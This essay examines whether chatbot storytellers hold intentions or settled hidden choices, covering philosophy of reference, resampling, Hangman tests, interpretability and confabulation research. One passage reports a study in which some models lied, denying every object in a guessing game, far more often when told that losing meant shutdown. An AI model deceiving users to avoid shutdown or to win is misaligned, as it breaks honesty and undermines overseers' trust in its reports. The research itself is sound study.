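Mallory tests this on ELIZA, the program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote to parody a psychotherapist. It played a character called DOCTOR, mostly by turning people's remarks into questions. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him build it, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum thought that such programs could induce "powerful delusional thinking". Mallory finds this implausible. If the secretary had believed that DOCTOR was a new kind of intelligent being, she would presumably have had qualms about switching it off at night. He thinks she was more like a theatregoer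 who cries when a character dies, and that she didn't want a colleague watching while she typed about her private life.

People can learn facts through such games. For example, anyone who uses a pocket calculator treats the marks on its screen as answers, though the calculator knows nothing about numbers. The answers are trustworthy because the calculator's workings reliably match arithmetic.

In the sextant example, the user plays one game of make-believe inside another. In the outer game, a character, the chatbot, is telling her a story, and in the inner game, the story's cursed sextant exists. If she asks the chatbot why it chose a curse and it answers "Because you wanted a ghost story", then in the outer game the chatbot had that reason. But this is a fact about a fictional character, like Sherlock Holmes's address. She could learn about the software from the answer only if the software's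 workings reliably matched what the character says about itself, as a calculator's workings match arithmetic.

Mallory's account has limits, several of which he accepts. He means it to apply only to the chatbots of his time, and it treats a simple script and a large language model alike. He also grants that some people really are deluded, such as someone who argues with a Twitter bot believing it is a person. A user who asks for the capital of Burkina Faso may not notice that she is imagining anything, so the make-believe must sometimes be very slight.

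### Playing a part

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) also treats the chatbot as a character, but focuses on how the model produces that character. A developer can turn a plain language model into a chatbot by placing hidden text before the conversation. This text describes one participant, such as a friendly and knowledgeable assistant, and often includes sample dialogue. The model then generates what that participant would plausibly say next. Because its training text includes novels, screenplays and interviews, it can do this for a wide range of characters, and the user's messages can push it from one character towards another.

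The comparison with an actor is imperfect, since an actor studies the part beforehand. Shanahan and colleagues think a model is more like an improviser, who starts with many possible characters and rules some of them out as the scene goes on. They say that a model playing twenty questions likewise starts with many possible secret objects and rules some out as it answers. They call the model, together with the software that samples its words, a *simulator*, and the characters *simulacra*. A simulacrum can seem to have beliefs and goals, but the simulator has none. If a model's training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup, it may say that France are the champions. On this account, the model is playing a helpful person who believes this, but doesn't believe it itself.

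This gives the ghost story a teller with intentions, the assistant character, who wants to help the user and offers her a cursed sextant to imagine. But those intentions belong to a character, so they are no more real than Dr Watson's. "Role-play" also isn't quite the right word for what the model does if Searle is right that pretending requires an intention to pretend. Shanahan and colleagues deny that the model has literal intentions, so they can't mean that it pretends in Searle's sense. They present role-play as a metaphor that lets people describe chatbots in ordinary psychological terms without taking those terms literally.

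The account has another weakness as evidence that models have no intentions. It concerns *base models*, which have been through only the first long stage of training, while the chatbots people use have also been through later stages. Shanahan and colleagues say it is unclear how well the metaphor applies after those stages, and that the distinction between the simulator and its characters may begin to break down.

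### New names for new things

Lederman and Mahowald offer an argument that models have intentions. They asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4, to pick a historical person, make up an unrelated name for them, and give true facts under the new name without revealing who it was. The model chose "Marion Starlight". It wrote that Starlight was born in the 18th century, wrote a famous pamphlet against the French monarchy, became increasingly paranoid, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. Lederman and Mahowald think "Marion Starlight" plausibly refers to Robespierre.

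This is hard to explain on the library view. A model's use of "Shakespeare" can inherit its reference from the training text, but nobody in the training text used "Marion Starlight" to refer to Robespierre. The other example is even harder to explain that way. A model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, names its parts, and uses those names to describe it. No earlier text could have referred to those parts, because they didn't exist until the model drew them.

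Perhaps some person's intention lies behind the new names. Lederman and Mahowald look for one in four places:

- *The people who rate answers in later training.* Their ratings push a model towards what people want, but Lederman and Mahowald expect that models without this training could do the task well enough too.
- *The developers.* A thermometer's maker intends its readings to stand for temperatures, including ones nobody has thought about, and developers might have a similarly general intention. But if one team built a model as a chatbot and another built the same model to measure how probable sentences are, it would be odd if only the chatbot's names referred to anything.
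- *The user who wrote the prompt.* She may intend the new name to refer to whomever the description fits. Yet if a random text generator had produced the same prompt by chance, the name would still seem to refer to Robespierre.
- *The reader.* The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever suggest that the right interpretation of a text is the one that gives its interpreter the most knowledge. This excludes writing by the wind, which is too random to teach anyone anything. But suppose some frogs evolved a croak that sounded like "rain" and made it only on nights before rain. A listener could learn about the weather from them, so the croak would seem to count as a word, which is hard to accept.

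Lederman and Mahowald think that the library view's best hope is to appeal to the reader, and that someone may yet solve the problem of the frogs. Their reply about the user is less convincing for ordinary chats, because it concerns a prompt that nobody wrote. They leave open whether the user's intentions are enough when a real person writes the prompt.

On a standard theory, also from Kripke, a person introduces a name by intending to use it for a particular individual, so if a model had intentions, they would explain how it introduces names. Lederman and Mahowald point out that *interpretationism*, a view in the philosophy of mind, gives a reason to credit models with such intentions. Interpretationists hold that something has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if assuming that it has them explains its behaviour well. A good explanation makes accurate predictions that cover a wide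 range of circumstances and are easy to work out. For example, saying that a friend buys coffee because she wants some is a good explanation, and is far more practical than working through the physics of her body. It is a bad explanation to say that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground, since nobody can predict when an apple will want to without already knowing when it will fall.

Suppose a user tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history. The model will probably add that Lu teaches students and reads French. In principle, the training data and the model's weights explain this, but it is much easier to predict if we assume the model believes Lu is a professor. The same is true of some things the model makes up. If it claims without evidence that Lu teaches at Harvard, we can predict that it will say Lu's office is in Cambridge. If its answers about everything were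 wildly inconsistent, interpretationists would stop attributing beliefs to it.

Such beliefs and intentions don't require consciousness or much intelligence, and on many views fish have them too. But not all philosophers accept interpretationism. Those who think an intention must be a particular kind of inner state will say that the model only behaves as if it had one. Lederman and Mahowald claim only that the new names are some evidence that models have intentions. They also have some sympathy with another response, that most of a model's text has derivative meaning but its new names don't refer to anything.

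Their main example is also a little less clear than it looks. The description fits Robespierre best, but Saint-Just sat on the same committee and died in the same purge. If the name refers to Robespierre rather than Saint-Just, either the description or something in the model determines that. The conversation alone doesn't show that the model had picked anyone before it began to describe him.

### When the thing named is fictional

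Robespierre existed, and the parts of the keyboard picture exist once the model has drawn them. But suppose the model adds to its ghost story that the sextant's maker was Silas Penhallow. It invented Penhallow, so there was no man it could have intended the name to refer to.

Some philosophers hold that an invented character's name refers to nothing. The storyteller only pretends to refer to someone, just as she pretends to assert things about him. In that case there is no new reference to explain, and the argument from new names gives no reason to think that the model has intentions. We would still need to explain how readers know what to imagine, but on Walton's view they could learn that from cracks in a rock that happened to spell out a story. The claim that someone must be doing the pretending depends on accepting Searle's view.

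Others hold that fictional characters exist as abstract objects that authors create. On this view Sherlock Holmes is a bit like a law or a melody. He has no body or physical location, but he came into existence when Conan Doyle wrote about him. Penhallow would be an abstract object too. Abstract objects can't drown, so "Penhallow drowned" is true only in the story. But "Penhallow is a stock character" is simply true, and the name in that sentence refers to the abstract object.

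The problem of new names then returns, since nobody who wrote the training text could have referred to a character who didn't exist yet. It is also unclear who created Penhallow. If creating a character takes an author's intention and the model has none, perhaps the user created him by treating the model's text as a story. If she didn't, there is no such character, and "Penhallow is a stock character" isn't true after all.

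Fiction also makes the evidence harder to assess. A reader can compare "Marion Starlight" with the historical record, and a wrong date would count against the idea that the model was referring to Robespierre. Because Penhallow is fictional, almost nothing the model adds about him can be wrong in that way. An interpretationist could still check whether the story is consistent. If Penhallow drowned in 1790 and the model later has his widow selling his tools, supposing that the model is keeping track of him helps explain the text. That supposition fails if the model instead has him opening a new shop in 1800.

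### Meaning something and knowing why

Even if interpretationists are right and the model does intend the user to imagine a cursed sextant, it doesn't follow that the model can say why it chose a curse. A novelist might reuse a cursed sextant from an abandoned draft she has forgotten, and give some other reason for the curse. She would still mean her story as much as any storyteller does.

An explanation can also be accurate without being meant. When a printer stops and displays "Paper jam in tray 2", a sensor in the tray has usually triggered the message, and the message correctly gives the cause. The printer has no intentions, so it means nothing by the message in Grice's sense. A model could likewise give an accurate account of why it wrote "cursed", one that depended on the hidden states that produced the word, even if the sceptics are right that it has never meant anything.

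## Is anything settled before the question is asked?

A printer can report a paper jam because the jam came before the message. Likewise, "its maker drowned" can be a report only if something about the drowning was there before the user asked. Here, a *commitment* is a fact about an invented thing that the text or the model's hidden states fix before anyone asks about it. The visible text fixes that the sextant is brass and cursed. It leaves the cause of the curse open, so any commitment about the cause would have to be in private notes or in the hidden states.

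Shanahan and colleagues argue that a chatbot normally doesn't commit to an answer before the question is asked. Their main example is the game of twenty questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. Suppose a model says it has thought of an object, and then says that the object isn't alive, is made of metal and fits in a pocket. A human player would have had something in mind from the start, perhaps a key. According to Shanahan and colleagues, the model hasn't picked an object. A key, a coin and a thimble all fit its answers, and each new answer only has to agree with the earlier ones.

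They also describe a way to check, using the button in many chat programs that discards the last reply and generates another. The user gives up and asks what the object was, and the reply is "a key". When she presses the button, the new reply may be "a thimble", which fits the earlier answers equally well. A player who had settled on a key would have given that answer both times. Shanahan and colleagues offer this as an argument and give no tally of games. They add that a developer can easily give the model a real secret by letting it write the object down, either in notes the user can't see or in code in the visible chat.

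### Resampling

Pressing the button many times is *resampling*, which means generating the next answer repeatedly from the same preceding text. An experimenter could save the sextant conversation up to "Why is it cursed?", have the model answer 20 times from that point, and sort the answers by the reason they give, ignoring differences in wording. Suppose eight answers say the maker drowned, six say a jilted navigator laid the curse, four say someone murdered a smuggler for the sextant, and two say a thief took it from a grave.

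Entropy measures how spread out these answers are. If *p* is the share of answers that give a particular reason, the entropy in bits is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over all the reasons. The shares here are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so the entropy is 0.529 + 0.521 + 0.464 + 0.332, or about 1.85 bits. Four equally common reasons would give 2 bits, the maximum for four reasons. If all twenty answers gave the same reason, the entropy would be 0 bits.

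All 20 runs had the same text before the answer and the same hidden states for that text, and differed only in the random draws. A result of 1.85 bits therefore means that the text and hidden states had barely narrowed the choice among these four reasons. Perhaps the hidden states did somehow contain the drowning, but 12 of the 20 answers still gave a different reason. A user who received one of the eight answers that gave the drowning would have no grounds for thinking that it was settled before she asked.

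The result depends on how finely the experimenter sorts the answers. If she sorts them only by whether a death caused the curse, the drowning and the murder count as the same answer, the split becomes 12 to 8, and the entropy falls to 0.97 bits. If she sorts them by whether the curse goes back to something a person did or suffered, all 20 answers agree and the entropy is zero, so the kind of cause can be settled while the particular cause is still open.

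Twenty identical answers may not mean that the model had settled on a cause. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so the answers will match (rounding errors aside) even if another cause was almost as probable. If the software samples tokens at random instead, a cause with a 10% probability would still be missing from about one in eight sets of 20 answers.

Genre convention is the more serious difficulty. Suppose a model writes that a count sleeps in a coffin and casts no reflection, and a user asks what is wrong with him. Every answer will be that he is a vampire. The model need not have settled this in advance, since anyone who knows vampire stories could work it out from the text when asked. The same may be true of the sextant if enough stories about cursed nautical instruments involve a drowned maker.

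An experimenter can control for this by giving the same conversation to a second model, which has the same text and genre knowledge but not the first model's hidden states. If a drowned maker is also the cause in 20 out of 20 of its answers, the text and shared knowledge are enough to explain the agreement. The first model might still have had a commitment, but its answers aren't evidence that it did.

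If the second model's answers vary among four reasons while the first model always gives the same one, the first model's answer depends on something besides the text. The first model may have already settled on a reason for this sextant's curse. Or it may tend to include a drowning in any story with a nautical instrument, which would produce the same answer even if it had represented no cause when it wrote "cursed". Asking it about other cursed instruments would help detect that tendency. But to show that a particular earlier state influenced the answer, an experimenter has to change that state and see whether the answer changes.

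### Secret words and secret illnesses

In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) tested silent choices in two games. In Hangman, the model is supposed to choose a secret word and show where the guessed letters occur in it. In the other game, the model plays a patient with a secret illness, and a simple program asks it about symptoms, as a medical student might.

After four turns, the researchers copied the conversation and continued each copy separately:

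1. In one copy, they asked the model to reveal its secret.
2. They assembled five candidates that fitted everything in the conversation so far, including the secret the model had just revealed.
3. In a separate copy for each candidate, they asked whether that was the secret, and told the model to answer only yes or no.

The model passed if it answered yes to the secret it had revealed and no to the other four. It also failed if it had already given the secret away in the visible conversation. A model that chose yes or no at random for each of the five would pass about one game in 32, or 3%.

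All four models could write private notes. The researchers deleted these notes after every turn in the baseline condition and kept all of them in another. In a third condition, the model followed a fixed routine of rewriting a short private note each turn. This note was usually under 100 tokens and took up roughly a tenth of the space of the full notes. The table gives the percentage of 50 games that each model passed.

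| Game and model | Notes deleted | All notes kept | Short note kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hangman, GPT-OSS 20B | 2 | 94 | 76 |
| Hangman, GPT-OSS 120B | 12 | 82 | 98 |
| Hangman, Qwen3 32B | 4 | 94 | 92 |
| Hangman, Qwen3 235B | 12 | 98 | 100 |
| Illness, GPT-OSS 20B | 2 | 66 | 70 |
| Illness, GPT-OSS 120B | 26 | 54 | 96 |
| Illness, Qwen3 32B | 12 | 16 | 18 |
| Illness, Qwen3 235B | 14 | 82 | 56 |

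Notes accounted for almost all the difference in Hangman scores. Four existing memory systems, which store and retrieve material from the conversation, scored between 0 and 14% because the secret word had never been in the conversation. The results for the illness game are less clear. Qwen3 32B did badly even with notes, and Baldelli and colleagues report that it tended to reveal the illness. GPT-OSS 120B passed a quarter of its games without notes. It may sometimes have silently settled on an illness and kept to it, or the symptoms may have pointed so clearly to one illness that it gave the same diagnosis in every copy.

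The low scores also combine different kinds of failure. In Hangman, GPT-OSS 120B often answered yes to several incompatible words, as one would expect if it had chosen none of them and was agreeing to each suggestion. GPT-OSS 20B usually answered no to every candidate, including the one it had named in another copy. This is also a failure in the game, but it is harder to interpret, because a model with no secret word would be correct to deny each candidate.

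Baldelli and colleagues also offer a proof that no system restricted to the visible conversation can guarantee success. Suppose the pattern shown is "_ _ z z" and the user guesses J. If the secret is "jazz", the model must put a J in the first space, and if the secret is "fuzz", it must say there is no J. But the visible conversation is the same in both cases, so the model's probabilities for its next words are also the same, and they can't be right for both secrets.

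The hidden states are also the same in both games, so the model can't be holding "jazz" in one and "fuzz" in the other. But the proof doesn't rule out a model that holds "jazz" in both. Such a model's weights and the wording of the opening message would together determine the secret, so the same opening would always lead to the same secret. The model could then answer consistently without writing anything down. The scores suggest that these four models rarely managed to commit to a secret this way.

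The researchers saw similar failures in the ordinary chat versions of ChatGPT with GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They attribute these to the chat services discarding the model's reasoning between turns. If a service keeps the reasoning, a word the model noted there can last until the end of the game.

A model may not stick to a secret even when the secret is written down. In *Lying to Win*, Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues (2026) had three models play a form of twenty questions in which each model chose from a list of three to five objects, such as a spoon, a fork and a knife. After some questions about the object's properties, they copied the conversation and asked about a different object in each copy. They counted a game as deceptive if the model denied every object.

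No model denied every object under the plain rules. When the instructions added that a model would lose if it said yes to the right object, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 235B denied every object in under 2% of games, and GPT-4o still never did. When the instructions said that a losing model would be "immediately terminated and shut down", Gemini denied every object in about 27% of games and Qwen3 in 42%, while GPT-4o again never did.

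The experiment by Marioriyad and colleagues tests whether a model will stick to a choice that is already in its text, though they describe it as a test of the model's internal choice. Their instructions required the model to write the name of its selected object in a special field on every turn, and each copy of the conversation included what it had written. The experiment couldn't have detected a model with no stable choice that said yes to different objects in two copies, because only denying all the objects counted as a failure. In the sextant example, then, even a private note saying "the maker drowned" wouldn't ensure that the model gave this as the reason.

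### A sport the model hasn't named

The games test hidden choices from the outside. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for them in the hidden states of Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Their method, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words a hidden state makes the model more likely to produce, immediately or later. It first calculates how a small change in the hidden state at one layer would alter the final layer's states, at the same token and at later ones. The result is a table of rates of change, called a Jacobian. The researchers average these tables over many positions in 1,000 pieces of text, which removes effects peculiar to any one of them. If *J* is the average table for a layer and *h* is a hidden state there, *Jh* approximates what that state contributes to the final layer. The model's usual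 last step converts *Jh* into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the highest-scoring tokens serve as a reading of the state.

The method also gives each token a direction in the hidden states, which the researchers can strengthen, weaken or swap for another token's. *J-space* is their name for the part of the hidden states that a few of these directions can combine to form. It accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the hidden states.

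In one experiment, researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it in one word. "Soccer" scored highly in the hidden states at the colon just before the name, and the model answered "Soccer". They then ran the same text again, but swapped the soccer direction for the rugby direction at every token and left the rest of each state unchanged, and the model answered "Rugby".

They repeated this with 14 categories, including countries and animals, and chose replacements that weren't among the model's ten most likely answers. The exchange moved the replacement into the top five in 88% of trials. When they built their directions another way and exchanged only the part outside the J-space, this happened in 5% of trials. So the model's answer depended on the contents of the J-space and didn't just correlate with them.

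This is good evidence that a particular, unwritten choice can exist in the hidden states and determine the answer, but it doesn't show that the choice existed for long. The model had to name the sport at once, and the researchers took their reading at the last possible moment, so they may have measured the answer as it was forming. The exchange also doesn't show where in the text the choice of soccer first arose, because the researchers changed the states at every token.

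The rhyme experiment tests for planning further ahead. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." At the start of the second line, "fight" was already present in the J-space. When the researchers replaced it with "light", the ending became "morning light". "Morning" comes before the rhyme, so the planned ending had affected an earlier word.

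A model can also keep something in the J-space while writing about something else. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a crooked painting. Partway through "crookedly", the top reading across several layers was "orange", a word that appeared in neither the instruction nor the sentence.

To keep an object secret through twenty questions, a model would have to do more than this. New material tends to displace what was already in the J-space. When the researchers gave the model long lists of unrelated words, they could detect only about six earlier words at any point in the list. When a list switched from animals to colours, the animals disappeared within a few words.

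This needn't destroy a secret, because later tokens can still attend to the earlier states. To keep to that secret when the user asks whether the object is metal, the model has to retrieve "key" from those states and answer accordingly. But it could just as easily give any answer that fits the conversation and work out a suitable object at the end. Hangman tests which of these a model does, though it was tested on different and probably smaller models. Naming a sport immediately doesn't test this. The Claude results therefore show that Shanahan and colleagues' picture is too simple just before a model names its choice, but they don't refute it for the long game it describes.

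### Planning ahead

A storyteller may also have decided something because the story will soon need it. Researchers call this planning, and they disagree about how much evidence is needed to establish it. Predicting a later word from the hidden states isn't enough. If a program counts 0, 2, 4, 6 by always adding two, an observer can predict the 6 from its state at 2, even though the program hasn't planned ahead.

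Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions for planning. For forward planning, the model must have a representation of a later word or concept that causes it to produce that word. For backward planning, the same representation must also cause the model to write earlier words that prepare for the later one. For example, a model reading "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", and this may cause it to write "Austin" two words later. But it would write "is" first whatever the capital was, so this isn't backward planning. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) sets a similar test, in which weakening the representation of the later word must change an earlier word.

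The English articles "a" and "an" offer a convenient test of whether a model plans ahead. A model completing "Someone who handles financial records is" should write "an" only because the next word is "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models with between 0.6 billion and 14 billion weights. The smallest models always wrote "a", while the largest wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. Before the largest model wrote the article, its hidden states already contained features (components that each respond to a recognisable concept) for "accountant". When the researchers switched such features off, the models made more mistakes with "an". When they amplified the features in cases the models had got wrong, the models often produced the right article.

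Here the plan is for the next word. Lindsey and colleagues had earlier found planning over a whole line in Claude 3.5 Haiku, so the researchers also tested couplets. They changed the rhyme sound in the hidden states at the end of the first line, and the larger Qwen models then switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is forward planning. The words leading up to the rhyme changed too, but they didn't make the rhyme easier to reach. A model steered towards the new rhyme was just as likely to produce it after the original words.

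Hanna and Ameisen found some planning over short phrases in ordinary prose. For example, when they amplified a feature for "night", a model might produce the whole phrase "in the night" and not just the noun. Such planning was more common in larger models, but even the 14-billion-parameter model rarely planned several words ahead. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the usual training does little to encourage planning. If a model predicts the wrong article during training, the text it continues from still contains the right one, so the error doesn't affect its prediction of the noun. Training models to continue from their own words may encourage more planning.

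Ma and Rui (2026) show in *Where's the Plan?* that relying on prediction alone can be misleading. They studied couplets in three families of open models, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, with up to 70 billion weights. They trained a probe, a simple program that looks for information in hidden states, to predict the coming rhyme word from the states at the line break. In the largest models of all three families, the probe predicted the word far better from those states than from states a little later in the line.

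They then replaced the hidden state at the line break with one from a couplet that had a different rhyme. If the model was using a plan stored there, its rhyme should have changed. Gemma-3-27B's rhyme changed up to 63% of the time, but the replacement had almost no effect on the other models. Those models continued to get the rhyme from the last word of the first line and made little use of the information that a probe could find at the line break. Model size doesn't fully explain the difference, because the 70-billion-parameter Llama was among the models that made little use of it.

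Ma and Rui also ran a test closer to ordinary storytelling, using a probe to predict the word eight tokens ahead in general text with no rhyme scheme. The probe did no better than guessing from how common each word was. A rhyme narrows the choices for a particular future word long before it arrives, and most prose has no equivalent.

A story's events might still be planned even if its exact words are not. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, asked four open models with 24 to 32 billion weights to "Write a long story", and collected 500 stories from each. Another model divided the 2,000 stories into 23,355 events, about 12 per story, and labelled each event by whether it changed something within a character, between characters, or in the world around them. Some events received more than one label. Three people checked a sample of the events, and a majority accepted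 92% of the sample.

The researchers then used the hidden states at the end of each event to predict what types of event would follow. In all four models, these predictions were better than ones based only on how common each type was, for at least the next four events. The researchers also trained predictors that used only a numerical summary of the text so far, made by a separate model. These play much the same role as the second model that reads the sextant conversation. If they can predict the next turn of the story equally well, the hidden states need not contain a plan. The hidden states gave significantly better predictions than both main text-only predictors for the next event, but not for any later event.

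This is some evidence that a model's hidden states contain more information about what happens next than another reader can easily get from the text. Better text predictors might do as well, and Jung and colleagues do not claim that the text lacks the information. When they shifted one model's hidden states along the direction associated with events between characters, it wrote a larger share of such events, but the quality of the stories fell somewhat. The same method did not give them this control over a second model, even though its hidden states had predicted the next event at least as well.

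The prediction is also very general. Someone who knew only that the next event would change a relationship between two characters could not infer that a navigator would curse a sextant because his fiancée had left him.

### What could have been fixed about the sextant

Even a private note such as "perhaps the maker died at sea" would have committed the model only loosely, because "perhaps" leaves it free to choose something else. Without any notes, the case that the model had already committed to a detail depends on how soon it was going to need that detail.

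Suppose the model's first message had continued, "It once belonged to an". When it wrote "an", the model may well have already had "admiral" or another suitable word in its hidden states. If it had written "cursed ever since its maker", it might also have represented the drowning a word or two before writing it. But the message stopped at "cursed", so no later words in it depended on a cause. The model could have represented one anyway, but these experiments give little reason to expect it to work out backstory it didn't need and keep it for a later question.

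At that point, the hidden states might well contain associations, such as the sea with a sextant and death with a curse. The J-space could therefore include "drowned" when the model wrote "cursed", which could make the model more likely to mention a drowning when the question came. That still wouldn't commit it to the maker having drowned. Gurnee and colleagues point out that their readings list the concepts present without showing how they fit together. A reading of "maker", "drowned" and "captain" would look the same whether the captain drowned the maker or the maker drowned the captain.

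The general outline of the backstory, a death or a wrong, was probably settled much more firmly than details such as the maker's name, the year he died and the ship he sailed on, unless the model had written those details in its notes. However, a second model would probably come up with the same outline.

An experimenter with access to the hidden states could look there for a commitment about the cause. If she could detect "drowned" at the point where the model wrote "cursed", she could replace it with "hanged", let the model continue normally, and resample its answer to the user's question. If 20 drownings became 20 hangings, and similar changes to unrelated words had no such effect, the answer would depend on something in place before the question. If the answers were spread over four reasons both before and after the change, "drowned" would have been only an association.

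An ordinary user can't do this, and asking again in the same conversation won't help. Once the model has written that the maker drowned, the drowning is part of the text, and later answers will probably agree with it whether or not the cause of death was settled before the question. To find out whether it was, the user has to go back to her original question and regenerate the reply several times.

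## Invention, confabulation, lying and error

Suppose the user regenerates the reply several times and gets several different origins for the curse. None of them is a mistake, because each one adds to the story. It would be more worrying if she asked why the model had chosen a curse and got a different answer each time, because those answers would be about something that really happened and so could be wrong.

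People often call such answers *confabulation*. The word comes from medicine, where doctors use it when patients fill gaps in their memory with events that never happened. A man who has been in hospital for a month might tell a nurse that he took the tram to work this morning. He believes it, so he isn't lying. More generally, to confabulate is to give an unfounded account of something one doesn't know about, and to offer it as true without meaning to deceive.

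A confabulated account can be true. A patient who can't remember breakfast may say that he had porridge, and be right because the ward serves porridge every day. He has still confabulated, because he would have said porridge whatever he had eaten.

The table compares confabulation with invention, lying and factual error, using four replies that the model might give about the sextant.

| Kind of statement | Example | Offered as true? | Does the speaker know better? | Does it rest on evidence? |
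|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | "Its maker drowned." | Only in the story | There is nothing to know | It needs none |
| Lie | "Nobody told me to add a curse." | Yes | Yes | No, the speaker's evidence points the other way |
| Factual error | "Columbus had a sextant, so there are centuries of wrecks to draw on." | Yes | No | Often, but the evidence is bad or misread |
| Confabulation | "I chose a curse because I was thinking of shipwrecks." | Yes | No | No |

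A model might tell a user, "Nobody told me to add a curse," when the developer's hidden instructions, placed before the conversation, told it to put a curse in every ghost story. The statement would be false, and the instructions contradicting it would have been in the model's input as it replied. Calling the statement a lie, rather than just false, also requires that a model can intend to deceive.

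The remark about Columbus is wrong because the sextant dates from the eighteenth century. When a chatbot makes a false statement like this, people usually say that it has hallucinated. They also use the word when a model had no source for what it said, as when it makes up a book to support a claim, but that is closer to confabulation. If the mistake about Columbus appears in the training text, the model had a source for it, though a poor one.

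It is harder to be sure about the shipwrecks. The model's hidden states may have represented shipwrecks when it wrote "cursed", and this may have helped produce the word. If the later answer depended on those states, it was a good report. If the model only worked out from the conversation that a curse on a sextant suggests shipwrecks, it confabulated, even if those states did help produce the word. The user couldn't tell these cases apart from the answer, because it would be the same sentence in both.

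Confabulation, as defined here, depends on whether an account is offered as true, not on whether the speaker believes it. A user who asks a sincere question will normally take the answer that way, so a model could confabulate even if it believes nothing and therefore can't lie. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the word "bullshit" for talk that someone produces without caring whether it is true, and that word may suit such a model better.

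### Reasons people give for their choices

Healthy people also give unfounded accounts of themselves. Nisbett and Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that when people say why they chose or liked something, they often report a cause they judge plausible, without consulting any memory of what influenced them.

In their best-known study, Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 shoppers which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When asked whether position might have mattered, virtually everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance at the interviewer. Nisbett and Wilson found the effect by accident while testing whether the smell of clothes affected people's choices. They saw it again when 378 people judged four different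 nightgowns.

Another of their studies is closer to the case of the sextant, because it concerned how some words make a later word more likely. They had 81 students memorise pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and then asked them to name a detergent, among other things. The pairs raised the average frequency of the words they were meant to prompt, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. The students could still remember nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them when asked to explain their answers. Instead, they said things like "My mother uses Tide" or "I like the Tide box".

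When asked directly about the word pairs, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably affected them. Even these answers may not have reflected self-knowledge, because no student reported an influence for some of the prompted words, while for others far more students reported one than the pairs could have influenced.

People also credit causes that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some copies left out a description of the baby's messy crib. The students who read the full text found it no more moving than those who read the cut one, but 86% of them said the description had added to its emotional impact. A novelist who explains why she included such a passage could be wrong about its effect on her readers in the same way.

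If people work out their reasons from general ideas about causes, an outsider with the same ideas should give the same reasons. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having women read a long application for a job at a crisis centre. They varied five details, including whether the applicant was attractive, whether she had spilled coffee during her interview, and whether the reader expected to meet her. They used the readers' ratings of her to calculate how much each detail had affected their judgments. They then compared these effects with what the readers said had influenced them, and with the predictions of other people who had only heard the details in summary.

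The table gives the correlations, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship.

| Judgement of the applicant | Readers' reports and outsiders' predictions | Readers' reports and real effects |
|---|---|---|
| How likeable she was | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| How sympathetic she would be | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| How intelligent she was | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| How flexible she would be | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The readers were very accurate about their judgements of intelligence, but the outsiders were at least as accurate, with a correlation of 0.98. Most people know that a good academic record makes a person seem clever, but few suspect that they will be kinder about an applicant they expect to meet. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that an accurate report is evidence of self-awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's prediction. This is also the reason for giving the sextant conversation to a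 second model.

They also give an example of how little private knowledge a person may need to explain himself. A man says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there. He may simply have asked himself why people enjoy parties, then checked that his six worst enemies weren't at this one.

### What the criticism leaves standing

Nisbett and Wilson admit several weaknesses in their studies. They chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, though their own predictions turned out to be no better than the participants' reports. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Position may also have been only one of several causes, so a shopper who named another cause could have been partly right. The studies do not show that people could never report accurately, for example if someone trained them to pay attention and interrupted them as they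 decided.

A more basic criticism is that the studies didn't test introspection. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article on the stocking study, argues that researchers have confused the process of deciding with the causes of that process. A shopper might know that she compared the weaves, hesitated, and settled on the last pair, without knowing that the order of the stockings had influenced her. It also argues that researchers have treated reasoning and looking back on a decision as introspection. If this is right, the stocking study gives us no grounds to distrust what people say about the experience of deciding.

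But the shoppers' explanations still left out something that had a large effect on what they chose. Someone who asks "Why did you choose these?" usually wants to know what made the difference, and so does a user who asks why a model produced an output. The shoppers' answers were a poor guide to what made the difference, whether or not they count as introspection.

The stocking study also can't show whose explanation was wrong. Its figures show that position influenced many of the shoppers, but a particular shopper who took the right-hand pair might have taken it wherever it lay.

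### Defending a choice one didn't make

Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) complained in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* that no experimental programme was continuing the work of Nisbett and Wilson's article, even though it was perhaps the most cited in recent consciousness research. To remedy this, they offered a method they had introduced a year earlier, which can show that an individual person's explanation is false.

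Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces. For each pair, the participant pointed to the face they found more attractive. The experimenter then gave them that photograph and, on some trials, asked why they had chosen it. On three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead, and asked the participant what they liked about it.

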